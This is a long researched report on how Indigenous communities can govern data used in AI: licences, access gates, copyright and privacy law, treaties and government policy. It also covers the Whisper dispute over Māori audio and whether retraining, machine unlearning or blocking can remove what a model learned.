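Hugging Face, the website where developers share most open models and datasets, lets whoever posts a dataset require visitors to request access and accept terms before they can download it. The steward can review each request by hand or have the site approve everyone who leaves a name and email address. Automatic approval screens very little, but it still keeps out crawlers, which can't fill in a form. Gating also gives the steward a list of who has the data, which an ordinary open licence doesn't. Okorie and Omino concede that once a creator has put a dataset online under an open licence, she may not be able to trace people who break its terms, let alone pursue them.

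Access gates can also set conditions on the use of works that copyright doesn't protect. Tarkowski mentions a project at Harvard's law library that puts public-domain works behind a gate. Nobody needs a licence to use these works, but a user who accepts terms to download a file has promised to follow those terms. Many old recordings of Indigenous people may also be in the public domain.

The Mozilla Foundation set up the Mozilla Data Collective, which hosts DhoNam, as a platform where people could share AI datasets while keeping ownership and control. Having to contact a dataset's creators takes users extra effort, which Tarkowski regards as deliberate, but it also makes users aware that those people exist. A licence like NOODL almost requires such a platform, because somebody has to check where users are and whether they have delivered the required benefit.

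A steward can refuse further downloads, but copies already downloaded stay on users' machines. Some contracts try to address this, such as the *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy and IP Agreement Template* that the Far North District Council in New Zealand publishes for map data. Tangata whenua, the Māori people of a particular place, approve each request, and each user gets a personal login to specific folders for a limited time. When the project ends, the logins stop working and the parties review how people used the data. Every user then deletes all copies or moves them to storage that the tangata whenua control, and signs a confirmation. Of these arrangements, this one comes closest to OCAP's principle of possession. It suits a planning consultant using a map better than an AI developer, because a model trained on the data would remain after the copies were deleted.

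### How much have people used them?

So far, the principles have rarely been written into licences and access rules. NOODL had only one dataset in April 2026, according to a report commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, one of NOODL's backers. Esethu started with one small dataset. Te Hiku Media forbids others to copy its licence without approval. Its team explained in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, a page updated in October 2023, that it was too small to answer every request and puts Indigenous communities and their supporters first.

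There is demand for licences like these. Rajab and colleagues describe an earlier project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a Namibian dialect, with English translations. The team never released the sentences because it could find no African licence that would benefit the people who had made them.

Funders are a large part of the explanation. Okorie told Tarkowski that funders of African datasets typically require CC0, and she wants them to let grantees choose. In her workshops, she found that many people who work on language technology use open licences without fully understanding them. Advocates of openness also resisted NOODL, arguing that it fences off a common resource. Tarkowski correctly replies that the licence is neither proprietary nor closed, but the critics have a point about the word "open" in its name. The Open Definition, a widely used test of what counts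 as open data, rules out licences that discriminate against any person or group, which NOODL does deliberately. Its defenders would do better to argue that this discrimination is fair.

Most African language projects have a more basic problem than choosing between open and tiered terms. The Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria, which helped to create NOODL, compiled a dataset on the legal aspects of 249 such projects. Three pairs of analysts audited the dataset in 2026 using different scoring methods, and all three pairs judged most of the projects inadequate.

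Gordon and Madekufamba (2026), in *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, rated 57 percent of the projects as medium risk and 37 percent as high, which leaves about 6 percent as low. Kolobe and Monyebodi (2026), in a study with the same title, scored copyright status, clarity of licensing, legal basis for use, and whether the project had analysed its intellectual property. They rated 144 projects as medium risk, 60 (24 percent) as high and 45 as low. The two studies agree closely on the medium-risk share, but the high-risk share depends on who does the scoring, so 37 percent is not a settled figure.

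Ngobeni and Hailu (2026) scored each project from 0 to 8 and also found most of them at medium risk or above. In five of their six project clusters, the typical licence status was "not stated" or "ambiguous". Universities led three of the clusters, while community and government bodies were largely absent. They conclude on their poster that communities have "almost no control" over the resources that others build from their languages. The audit supports a slightly weaker claim, that the projects' documents rarely show such control, because a project could consult a community for months without mentioning it in the published paper.

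A poster by Gordon and Madekufamba reports that a project's funding source and commercial intentions were the best predictors of clear licensing, and that where its authors lived had little influence. If that is right, funders might help more by requiring a clear licence of any kind than by requiring CC0.

### Measured against CARE and OCAP

The table sets each instrument against the two frameworks. First Nations wrote none of these instruments, so OCAP serves here only as a yardstick.

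| Instrument | Informs or binds | CARE principles it serves | OCAP principles it serves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga licence (Papa Reo API) | Binds, by signed agreement | Collective benefit, Authority to control, Ethics | Control, Access, Possession | Ownership, which guardianship replaces; any duty on users to train people or report back |
| NOODL | Binds, if the provider can find the user | Collective benefit, part of Responsibility | Ownership, some Control | Possession; bans on harmful uses |
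| Esethu | Binds, with a contract for commercial users | Collective benefit | Ownership and Control, but for the makers | Possession; a community decision-maker; bans on harmful uses |
| TK and Biocultural Labels | Inform | Authority to control and Ethics, as stated wishes | None with any force | Power to refuse |
| IEEE 2890 | Informs | Responsibility | None | Control; benefit |
| Gated access, including the Mozilla Data Collective | Binds those who accept the terms | Authority to control | Access, some Control | Benefit, unless the terms add it; Possession after download |

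Collective benefit is the easiest principle to write into a licence, because a lawyer can turn it into a fee or a promise of computing time. Possession is the hardest. Te Hiku keeps possession by offering a service while holding the models and data itself, which takes engineers and servers that most communities don't have.

Neither NOODL nor Esethu separates training from testing. A community that wants to let companies test their speech recognisers on its recordings but not train on them, or the other way round, would have to write that term itself.

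## Can a community enforce the principles?

CARE and OCAP have no legal force of their own. The First Nations Information Governance Centre owns the OCAP trademark, so it can sue someone who misuses the name but not someone who ignores the principles. A court will act only if the community has a claim the law already recognises, such as breach of contract or copyright infringement by the developer.

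### Contracts and licences

A contract binds only the people who made it. Suppose the linguist who recorded the elder's story signed a contract with her nation to use it only for teaching. If he breaks the contract, the nation can sue him, but it can't use the contract to sue a company that copied the story from his university's website.

Terms of use on a website don't help much if visitors never have to accept them. In 2024 a federal judge in California found that Meta's terms did not prohibit the company Bright Data from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. An access gate avoids this problem by making visitors agree to the terms before they can reach the data.

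US courts have disagreed about whether terms of use can protect material in which the steward owns no copyright. In 1996 an appeals court enforced the terms on a CD-ROM of telephone listings, which nobody could copyright. In 2024 a California judge dismissed a claim by X, formerly Twitter, that Bright Data had broken X's terms by copying public posts, partly because X's users owned the copyright in those posts. A community that uses terms to restrict access to old public-domain recordings can't be sure that a court would enforce them.

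Winning a contract case may not achieve much either. Courts usually award money for financial loss, and a nation that never meant to sell the story would struggle to prove any. The nation can improve its position by writing into the contract a fixed sum payable on breach and a duty to return or delete the data.

A licence can be enforced against people who never signed it because it rests on copyright, which binds everyone. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of a free software licence may be infringing copyright, so the copyright owner can seek an injunction even though the software cost nothing. Community data licences depend on the same reasoning, but they require someone to own the copyright, and often the community doesn't.

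In New Zealand and Britain, the copyright in a sound recording first belongs to whoever arranged the recording. For the elder's story, that is probably the linguist or his university. The words are a separate work, and a speaker is the author of words she composes, even if someone else records them. But if she is repeating a story as her grandmother told it, she may have added too little to count as its author, and any copyright in the story may have expired long ago. A 1996 treaty on performers' rights also covers people who perform "expressions of folklore", but it gives those rights to the performer, not to her people.

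In *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998), an Australian court came closer than most to recognising a group's claim. A company had printed a painting by John Bulun Bulun, a Ganalbingu artist, on fabric without permission, and admitted infringing his copyright. Another Ganalbingu man argued that the whole people also owned the copyright, because the painting showed a sacred place and their law governed who could depict it. The judge rejected shared ownership but found that the artist owed his people a duty to protect the work, and suggested that they might have been able to sue if he had failed to. That duty would help when the copyright owner is a member of the community, but a university that owns a recording because it supplied the tape recorder may not owe the same duty.

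Copyright doesn't cover a language itself. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre asked the Wikimedia Foundation to remove a Wikipedia article about palawa kani, a language the centre had reconstructed from historical records, and the foundation refused for that reason. A developer can therefore learn and use the vocabulary and grammar in a community's dictionary, although copying the dictionary's definitions and example sentences may still infringe copyright.

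### Where developers need no permission

Even if a community owns the copyright, a developer may not need its permission. In the United States, the main exception is fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original.

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training a model on books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent central library was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the model reproduced their books for users, so the ruling doesn't settle whether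 that would be fair use.

The piracy claims matter most for communities, because they suggest that how a developer obtained the recordings can decide a case even if the training was lawful. A firm that lied to get past an access gate would probably be worse off than one that crawled a public page. The settlement paid roughly $3,000 a book, but only for books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, so an archive that had never registered its tapes would have received nothing on those terms.

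In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but he wrote that training on protected works without permission would often be illegal. He thought the strongest argument against such training was that a model could flood the market with competing works, but the thirteen authors who sued had offered little evidence of that. His ruling covered only those thirteen. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* treats both decisions as limited to their own facts. A nation whose teachers sell language courses might do better with that argument if it could show that cheap AI-generated courses were replacing theirs.

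The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled the other way on 29 September 2026. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS and took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that ROSS's use was not fair because it served much the same purpose as Westlaw's and was meant to compete with it.

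ROSS's program only returned passages from existing court opinions. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to come up in generative AI cases. The ruling would help a nation most against a company that trained on its online dictionary in order to sell a rival dictionary. It would be less useful against a company that trained a general-purpose model on the dictionary along with billions of other pages.

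The next ruling on generative AI may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined lawsuits of authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and that on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. In one of them, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which lobbies for copyright owners, argues that a real market in licences for AI training now exists, so a developer that trains without paying harms that market.

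Both California judges rejected that argument. If Stein accepts it, a community that charges for commercial use, as the makers of the Esethu licence do, could count its lost fees as harm. The argument would be less help to a community that wants to keep a story out of training altogether. Fair use is largely about money, so it has no obvious place for the harms that CARE's Ethics principle covers, such as strangers hearing a story that only certain people should tell. Many archive recordings are unpublished, which may help a little, since courts tend to protect unpublished works more strongly.

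Other countries write their exceptions into statute. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (analysing large amounts of material by computer), and contract terms that forbid this have no effect. If a Sámi archive in Sweden lets a university read its transcripts, it can't use copyright or the contract to stop researchers there from mining them for science, although privacy law still applies. Anyone else may mine works too, including for profit, unless the rightsholder has opted out. If a museum owns the recordings, the museum decides whether to opt out. Japan's exception is broader and has no formal opt-out, though it doesn't cover copying that unreasonably harms the owner.

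In October 2025 Australia's attorney-general ruled out a text-mining exception for AI training. That decision protects Aboriginal works against copying in Australia, but copyright law applies country by country, and most large developers train elsewhere. In Britain, Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image model, because it couldn't show that the training had happened there.

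### Tribal law

Some Indigenous nations can avoid the question of copyright by making their own law. A tribe in the United States can require a permit for research on its reservation and fine anyone who works without one. But its power over non-members is narrow. Under *Montana v. United States* (1981), a tribe generally can't regulate what non-members do on land within the reservation that non-members own. The exceptions are when the non-member has entered into a relationship with the tribe or its members, such as a contract, and when the conduct threatens the tribe's political integrity, economic security, health or welfare.

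A linguist who signs a research agreement and records on the reservation easily fits the first exception, but a company that copies the recording from a university server in another state almost certainly doesn't. A tribe could argue that mass copying of a sacred archive threatens its welfare, but the Supreme Court has read the second exception strictly and tied both exceptions to conduct on the reservation.

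A tribe can extend its legal authority by stating in its research agreements that tribal law applies and that the other party accepts the tribal court's jurisdiction. If the other party's assets are outside the tribe's territory, the tribe has to ask a state or federal court to enforce the tribal court's judgment, and that court will first check that the tribal court had jurisdiction.

Disability organisations can't make law of this kind, so they depend entirely on contracts, on copyright in datasets they made themselves, and on the rights of individual members.

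### Privacy law

Privacy law can protect recordings that copyright doesn't cover. Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company needs a person's written consent before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of her face. She can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition service from photographs on the web, settled such claims in 2025 by giving the people in the case a company stake then valued at about $52 million.

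This law may not cover speech recognisers. A recording becomes a voiceprint only when someone extracts features from it that can identify the speaker, and software can turn speech into text without doing that.

The larger difficulty is that privacy rights belong to individuals. Each Clearview claimant had a claim because of her own face, but a nation has no face or voice on which to base one. The European Union's data protection regulation doesn't cover dead people, which leaves out many of the speakers in old language archives. Under US health-privacy rules, a hospital may share records without asking anyone if it removes eighteen kinds of identifying detail, such as names and street addresses. Ethnicity isn't one of the eighteen, so a company could buy such records, train a model to predict addiction or mental illness among Native American patients, and sell the model to insurers without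 legally breaching any patient's privacy.

A member's own consent also gives a company most of what privacy law requires, whatever her nation thinks.

New Zealand gives group interests limited legal recognition. Its Privacy Commissioner issued a code in 2025 that requires organisations planning to use biometric systems, such as face recognition, to consider the cultural effects on Māori when deciding whether the use is proportionate. The code gives Māori no veto, but it is binding, so an organisation that ignores these effects breaches it.

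### Treaties and declarations

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is a General Assembly resolution, so it does not bind states as a treaty would. In May 2024, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright, adopted a treaty that concerns Indigenous knowledge. It requires patent applicants whose inventions are based on genetic resources, or on traditional knowledge about them, to disclose where these came from, including which Indigenous people provided the knowledge. The treaty takes effect once fifteen countries have ratified it, and Malawi was the first to do so.

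This has little to do with most AI training. It doesn't cover songs, stories or languages, and it concerns patent applications, which most developers never file for a dataset. It could matter if a drug company used a model trained on records of healing plants to find a new medicine and then applied for a patent. But an applicant who doesn't know the source may declare that, and a company that got the idea from a model could often do so truthfully. Failure to disclose isn't by itself a ground for cancelling the patent.

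Māori have a stronger basis in the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. The Māori text promises the chiefs authority over their *taonga*, or treasures. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates claims that the Crown has broken the Treaty, found that the Māori language is a taonga. It became an official language in 1987, and a 2016 Act affirms that it is a taonga of Māori and their tribes.

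In 2021 the Tribunal dealt directly with digital data in a claim over the Trans-Pacific trade agreement, which limits a government's power to stop companies from moving data abroad. The Tribunal found that the limit put Māori knowledge at significant risk and that the Crown had failed in its duty to protect that knowledge. It made no recommendations because the Crown and the claimants were in talks.

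The Treaty of Waitangi binds the Crown, not AI companies. The Waitangi Tribunal can usually only make recommendations, and the courts generally apply the Treaty only where Parliament has written it into a statute. Claiming that data is a taonga (a treasure) is therefore a strong argument for asking the government to act, but a weak one for suing a developer.

Parliament can turn such an argument into a right, as New Zealand's did for the haka "Ka Mate", which the national rugby team performs. A 2014 Act lets the tribe Ngāti Toa require certain commercial users, publishers and film-makers to acknowledge its chief Te Rauparaha as the composer, but the tribe can't refuse permission or charge a fee. Kenya went further in 2016 with a law that lets communities authorise or refuse the use of their traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, although it would be harder to enforce against a developer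 in California.

Canada's Parliament passed the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act in 2021. The Act requires the federal government to take all measures necessary to make federal laws consistent with the Declaration, and to carry out an action plan. The Supreme Court of Canada said in 2024 that the Act makes the Declaration part of the country's law, and judges are still working out what that means in particular disputes. Here too, the duties fall on the government. A First Nation could use the Act to challenge a federal department that gave the Nation's health records to an AI company, but it would have a much harder time using the Act against the company.

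### What governments have been asked for, and what they have done

Measure 30 of Canada's action plan commits the government to "sufficient sustainable support" for Indigenous data sovereignty, according to the Assembly of First Nations' *Implementation of the First Nations Data Governance Strategy* (2025), a resolution that the Assembly's executive adopted in November 2025. In 2020 the First Nations Information Governance Centre had proposed a network of regional centres to manage data for First Nations, and the 2021 federal budget paid for a first phase, with ten regional teams to plan them. The chiefs complained that the support had stopped when this money ran out on 31 March 2025. The resolution affirms that First Nations have an inherent right to own, control, access and possess their data, and asks for money to build the centres.

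Funding directly affects enforcement. A First Nation with no data staff is unlikely to notice that a developer has broken a contract, let alone hire lawyers.

The chiefs took up AI a month later in the Assembly of First Nations' *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which they adopted by consensus on 3 December. They complained that outsiders had used First Nations data without authorisation to make products that misrepresented their languages and cultures. They also noted that the Assembly had no seat on the task force advising the government on its AI strategy, and that a European treaty on AI and human rights, which Canada had signed that February, did not address Indigenous rights.

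The resolution asks for several things:

- The Assembly is to send the government a policy with "strict regulations" for First Nations data in AI, in line with OCAP. The rules should make AI systems transparent, guarantee compensation for the use of First Nations data and knowledge, promote responsible sharing, and secure data sovereignty.
- The government should get the free, prior and informed consent of First Nations that its own use of AI may affect, especially in services such as health benefits.
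- Federal AI programmes should set aside money for language projects that First Nations lead.
- The Assembly's languages committee, working with others, is to produce a national strategy on AI and First Nations data by December 2026.

That deadline has arrived, and it isn't clear whether the committee will meet it. The resolution doesn't bind the government or any company, because the Assembly is an advocacy body and doesn't make law. It also allows for disagreement among First Nations, because it affirms that a national strategy should not hold back regional or local approaches.

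The federal government published its own AI strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), the government promised a "more sovereign economy" and the protection of "our privacy and our data". Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, found little in the strategy about new privacy rules. The word "copyright" doesn't appear in its fifty pages, as Global News' *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’* (2026) pointed out, although the minister for AI had promised to address copyright. The government has also introduced a privacy bill, C-36, which AI Governance Tracker's *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* lists at first reading in the House of Commons. An earlier bill to regulate AI systems died in January 2025 when the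 prime minister at the time suspended Parliament.

"Sovereignty" can mean different things to Ottawa and to a First Nation. Hogan-Stacey (2026), writing from a Haudenosaunee perspective in *Beneath the cloud, the land*, asks how Canada's push for digital sovereignty can coexist with its promises of Indigenous self-determination. Ottawa mostly wants to depend less on American technology. A Canadian-owned data centre in Ontario would serve that aim, but a First Nation that stored its records there would still rely on somebody else's machines. Indigenous leaders were still asking for control of their own data in November, according to *IA et désinformation* (2026), a report by the parliamentary television channel CPAC on fears about AI and disinformation.

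Australia's main measure is a 2024 framework that directs federal agencies to work in partnership with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people on how the agencies collect and use Indigenous data. Because it is an instruction to public servants, communities can't enforce it in court and it doesn't apply to companies.

In 2023, Māori experts published a detailed Māori data governance model for New Zealand's public service, but agencies have no legal duty to follow it. In its July 2025 AI strategy, the government chose a "light-touch" approach and planned no new AI law.

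### Has any community enforced its terms?

As of December 2026, no community appears to have enforced CARE, OCAP or a community licence against an AI developer in court. In the best-known Indigenous data case, the Havasupai Tribe won a settlement from Arizona State University in 2010, but that case concerned blood samples, and the university had dealt with the tribe directly.

One reason for the lack of cases is that a community can't sue over copying it doesn't know about, and developers rarely publish full lists of their training data. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the European Union have had to publish a summary of their training data. The official template requires them to list only the largest tenth of the websites they crawled, measured by the amount of material taken. A small language archive will rarely be among them, so its owners usually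 can't learn from the summary whether the company used it.

Communities do have some cheaper remedies. If a developer posts a copy of a dictionary on a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub, the copyright owner can send a takedown notice under US law, and the site will usually remove the file to protect itself from being sued. The notice still requires a copyright, and it removes only the copy on that site. No Indigenous language project is known to have come much closer to enforcement against AI developers than the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which demanded that AI repositories delete its data.

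Te Hiku Media can cut off a user who breaks the agreement without going to court or proving who owns the copyright in anyone's voice.

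## What control is left once a model has been trained?

Unlike Te Hiku, a community whose recordings were used to train someone else's model can't cut off that model's users. Even if the community wins in court, or the developer agrees to return the recordings, the model keeps what it learned from them.

Many Indigenous communities are trying to get their data back. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that people at Papawai Marae in New Zealand are working out how to repatriate data that outsiders took about their land and water, and how to host it on their own land. This is the most literal form of possession under OCAP. Repatriation works well for maps and surveys. It can also work for a recording that a developer has copied but not yet used, because the developer can still delete the copy. Once the developer has trained a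 model on the recording, deleting the copy is no longer enough. When Anthropic settled with authors over pirated books, it agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. If a developer also publishes the weights, other people can fine-tune them or train new models on their output, and those people have no recording to return.

### The Whisper dispute

On 21 September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a family of speech recognisers that transcribe dozens of languages and translate them into English. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected about 680,000 hours of audio from the web that already had transcripts, most of it in English. According to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, 1,381 hours were in te reo Māori, the Māori language. That is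 0.2 percent of the total, but still eight weeks of uninterrupted speech.

The Māori figure of 1,381 hours depends on software that guessed the language of each clip from its sound. If the transcript was in the same language, OpenAI kept the clip as an example of transcription. If the transcript was in English, OpenAI used the clip as an example of translation, and the transcript could not confirm the guess. OpenAI's team found that most of the speech labelled as Welsh with English translations was actually English. Some of the Māori hours may also be mislabelled, and only OpenAI can check.

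Members of Te Hiku's team criticised the release in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). The software developer Simon Willison picked out their main questions in his blog post *8th February 2023* (Willison, 2023): where the makers of such models had got Indigenous data, who had given them access to it, and who had given them the right to build something from it and publish the result. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Context that AI tools could help to revive Indigenous languages, but that the communities the data came from should decide whether anyone uses it and for what.

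Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, proposed retraining and re-releasing OpenAI's Whisper models without the Māori language, and working with Māori to settle how others may use their data. She made the proposal in *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on one of Whisper's Hugging Face pages. Sanchit Gandhi, a Hugging Face engineer, replied that only OpenAI could retrain the models, because it had released eleven models but not the training audio. He suggested blocking the marker that Whisper uses for Māori, to stop the models from transcribing in that language.

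Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku then explained that the team wanted to know what data OpenAI had used, where they came from and how the company had obtained them. The team was not asking for a copy of the dataset. Gandhi answered a separate question about FLEURS, a public benchmark that OpenAI had used to test Whisper, but nobody in the thread could answer the question about Whisper's training data.

OpenAI did not post in the thread, did not respond to Context's request for comment, and does not appear to have answered publicly since. In November 2023 it released a new version, Whisper large-v3, which still covers Māori. The company trained it partly on about four million hours of audio that the previous version had transcribed, so some of what the older model had learned passed into the new one.

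### Retraining

Mitchell's remedy was to remove the data from the training set and train a new model from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often call this the "gold standard".

OpenAI could not work out what the Māori clips did to Whisper's weights and reverse it, because of how it trained the model. The company cut the audio into 30-second segments, fed them to the original models in batches of 256, and adjusted the weights after each batch, about a million times in all. The 1,381 hours of Māori audio make roughly 166,000 segments, and there was about one Māori segment for every two batches. Each adjustment combined the effects of all 256 segments and depended on the weights left by earlier batches. After the first Māori segment, every later adjustment was therefore slightly different from what it would otherwise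 have been, even when the audio was Korean or Spanish.

Retraining avoids the problem but throws away all the earlier work. *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) calls it computationally infeasible for large language models. Whisper is much smaller, so OpenAI could probably have afforded to retrain it. A developer can also plan ahead by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. If someone withdraws a recording, the developer retrains only one of the models. Bogen and colleagues point out that such methods can't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

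A cheaper option is for the developer to collect removal requests and act on them when it trains its next version. OpenAI was going to train large-v3 anyway, and leaving out the Māori audio would have added little to the cost. The older model's transcripts would still have carried some of the Māori audio's influence, unless OpenAI had retrained that model too.

Retraining Whisper without Māori also wouldn't stop other people from adding the language back. On the FLEURS test, the small Whisper model had a word error rate of 59.5 percent in Māori. The Hugging Face page *Whisper Small Maori* reports 30.5 percent for a version fine-tuned on Māori recordings from FLEURS. The scores may not be strictly comparable, because OpenAI standardizes spelling and punctuation before it counts errors, but the improvement is large. Researchers have adapted the same small model to Baniwa, an Amazonian language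 that isn't on Whisper's language list, and got a word error rate of 37.5 percent. They used about half an hour of recordings, mostly single words and short phrases. A Whisper retrained without Māori would be a worse starting point for a Māori product, but somebody with a few hours of recordings could still use it.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is a group of methods that try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without training it again from the beginning. The developer sorts examples into a "forget set" and a "retain set" and continues training with a new goal. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the goal roughly like this:

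minimise L_forget(θ) + λ × L_retain(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights. L_forget is low when the model does badly on the material it should forget, and L_retain is low when the model still does well on everything else. λ sets how much priority the developer gives to keeping the model's other abilities.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training by adjusting the weights to make the model's predictions worse on the data it should forget. It often goes too far and ruins the model, so researchers have developed gentler versions. Other methods scramble the model's internal representation of the unwanted material, or train the model to answer "I don't know".

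Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods by trying to make a Llama model with 8 billion weights forget a set of biosecurity texts. They found that the usual multiple-choice tests overstated success, because a model can fail them and still reveal the knowledge in free-form answers. Gradient-ascent methods held up better when someone retrained the model on part of the forgotten material, while scrambling methods held up better when someone fine-tuned it for an unrelated purpose. Once the weights are published, a community can't know which of these a stranger will do.

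*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a good test of whether a model has forgotten. Researchers make it unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and then ask about the others. If the others come back, they must still have been in the weights, since nobody taught them again. The paper cites Deeb and Roger (2024), who found that models recovered more than 88 percent of the knowledge that leading methods had been used to remove. The method in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), designed for models that handle both images and text, held up much better. After the model was retrained on 20 percent of the forgotten images, its accuracy on questions about the forgotten material rose only from 29.3 to 30.6 percent.

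Most of this research concerns text. The closest test to the elder's situation is in *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026). Ok, Han and colleagues fine-tuned a speech recogniser on English recordings, then tried to make it forget five of the speakers. They also trained a comparison model without recordings of those five. To look for traces of the speakers, they built an "attacker", a program that guesses from a model's internal numbers whether a voice was in the training data. Random guessing scores about 50 percent.

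| Model | Word error rate on the five speakers | Attacker's score on the five speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 8.9% | 60.1% |
| Retrained without them | 11.1% | 52.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 99.6% | 64.4% |
| Ok and colleagues' method | 9.6% | 52.6% |

After gradient ascent, the model got nearly every word wrong when one of the five speakers talked, yet the attacker could more easily tell that they had been in the training data. The speakers lost the service without gaining any privacy. SCRUB, another standard method, also pushed the word error rate to 99.6 percent. The new method did much better on both counts. It matched the retrained model almost exactly on the attacker's score, and the model still understood the five speakers about as well as it would understand strangers.

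That result suits a woman who wants a company to forget her voice but still wants to use its dictation software. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025), which tested forgetting a single speaker with the smallest Whisper model, points out that a person may instead ask that a speech recogniser be unable to transcribe her accurately, to protect her privacy.

None of these tests involved trying to remove a language. Ok and colleagues' method keeps what the model learned about English from the five speakers and removes only the traces of their voices. A nation that wanted its language out of Whisper would need to remove what the model learned about the language itself. The nearest tool would be something like gradient ascent, which would break the model for the nation's own members.

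### Blocking and withdrawing

Before transcribing, Whisper predicts a marker for the language it hears, choosing from 99, and this marker steers the rest of its output. Gandhi suggested setting the probability of the Māori marker to zero. With this setting, Whisper would rarely produce Māori transcripts by accident, so the idea could suit a company that wanted to respect Te Hiku's objection.

Blocking Whisper from detecting speech as Māori would leave the trained weights unchanged. The setting belongs to the software that runs the model, so anyone else who downloaded Whisper could leave it out. A user may also be able to bypass language detection by specifying in advance that the speech is Māori. With the block in place, the model would still process Māori speech, but it would pick the next most likely language and write something, perhaps Māori words in odd spelling or a garbled English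 sentence. This would mainly disadvantage Māori speakers who wanted to use the software.

A stricter service could refuse Māori audio altogether, but it would need a program to recognise Māori, and somebody would have to train that program on Māori recordings. Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with Spider-Man, since a filter that keeps him out of a system's pictures must be able to recognise him.

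Withdrawing the whole model is more thorough, and regulators have sometimes required it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models built from users' photos without proper consent. Deletion could work because Everalbum held the models itself. OpenAI, by contrast, published Whisper under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. If OpenAI took down every official copy, people would still have the copies they had already downloaded. A community negotiating with a developer should therefore give at least as much attention to whether the developer will publish the weights as to when it will delete the recordings.

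Published weights do help communities in one way, by letting a nation transcribe its archive with Whisper on its own computer without sending the tapes to anyone.

### Finding the data first

Mahelona's request for provenance was more modest than Mitchell's request for retraining, but most other remedies depend on provenance. Nobody can withdraw a recording, or charge for it, without knowing that the developer has it. Provenance can also matter in court, as it did for Anthropic's pirated books. Even OpenAI would need to trace its data before it could retrain without Māori. If it deleted everything its software had labelled Māori, it might remove some English and leave in Māori speech that the software had mislabelled.

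OpenAI could probably have told Mahelona a good deal. Radford and colleagues write that they ranked their data sources by size and by how many errors an early model made on them, then inspected sources by hand to remove the poor ones, so they must have known which source each clip came from. A company may still not want to publish such a list, because copyright owners could use it to sue.

Software can help find Indigenous material in public document collections. *IKTRACE* searched 417 public documents about the Canadian Arctic, totaling about 31,000 pages. Its makers developed the search categories with Inuit partners, who particularly wanted control over the endangered dialect Inuinnaqtun and proper credit, for example for an elder who had coined a new term.

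One part of the system picked out more than 100,000 names, such as those of people, places and organisations. An expert reviewed a fifth of them and accepted 94.87 percent of those reviewed. Another part had the harder job of finding passages on themes such as Indigenous rights, or whether an author treats a community as a partner or as a passive subject. It found more than 6,500 matches. Three experts checked 105 of these and judged that 68 (65 percent) were in the right category and 82 (78 percent) would be useful to communities. A third part, which uses a language model, sometimes invented connections. The reviewers were researchers who work closely with Indigenous communities, and community members have yet to review the output.

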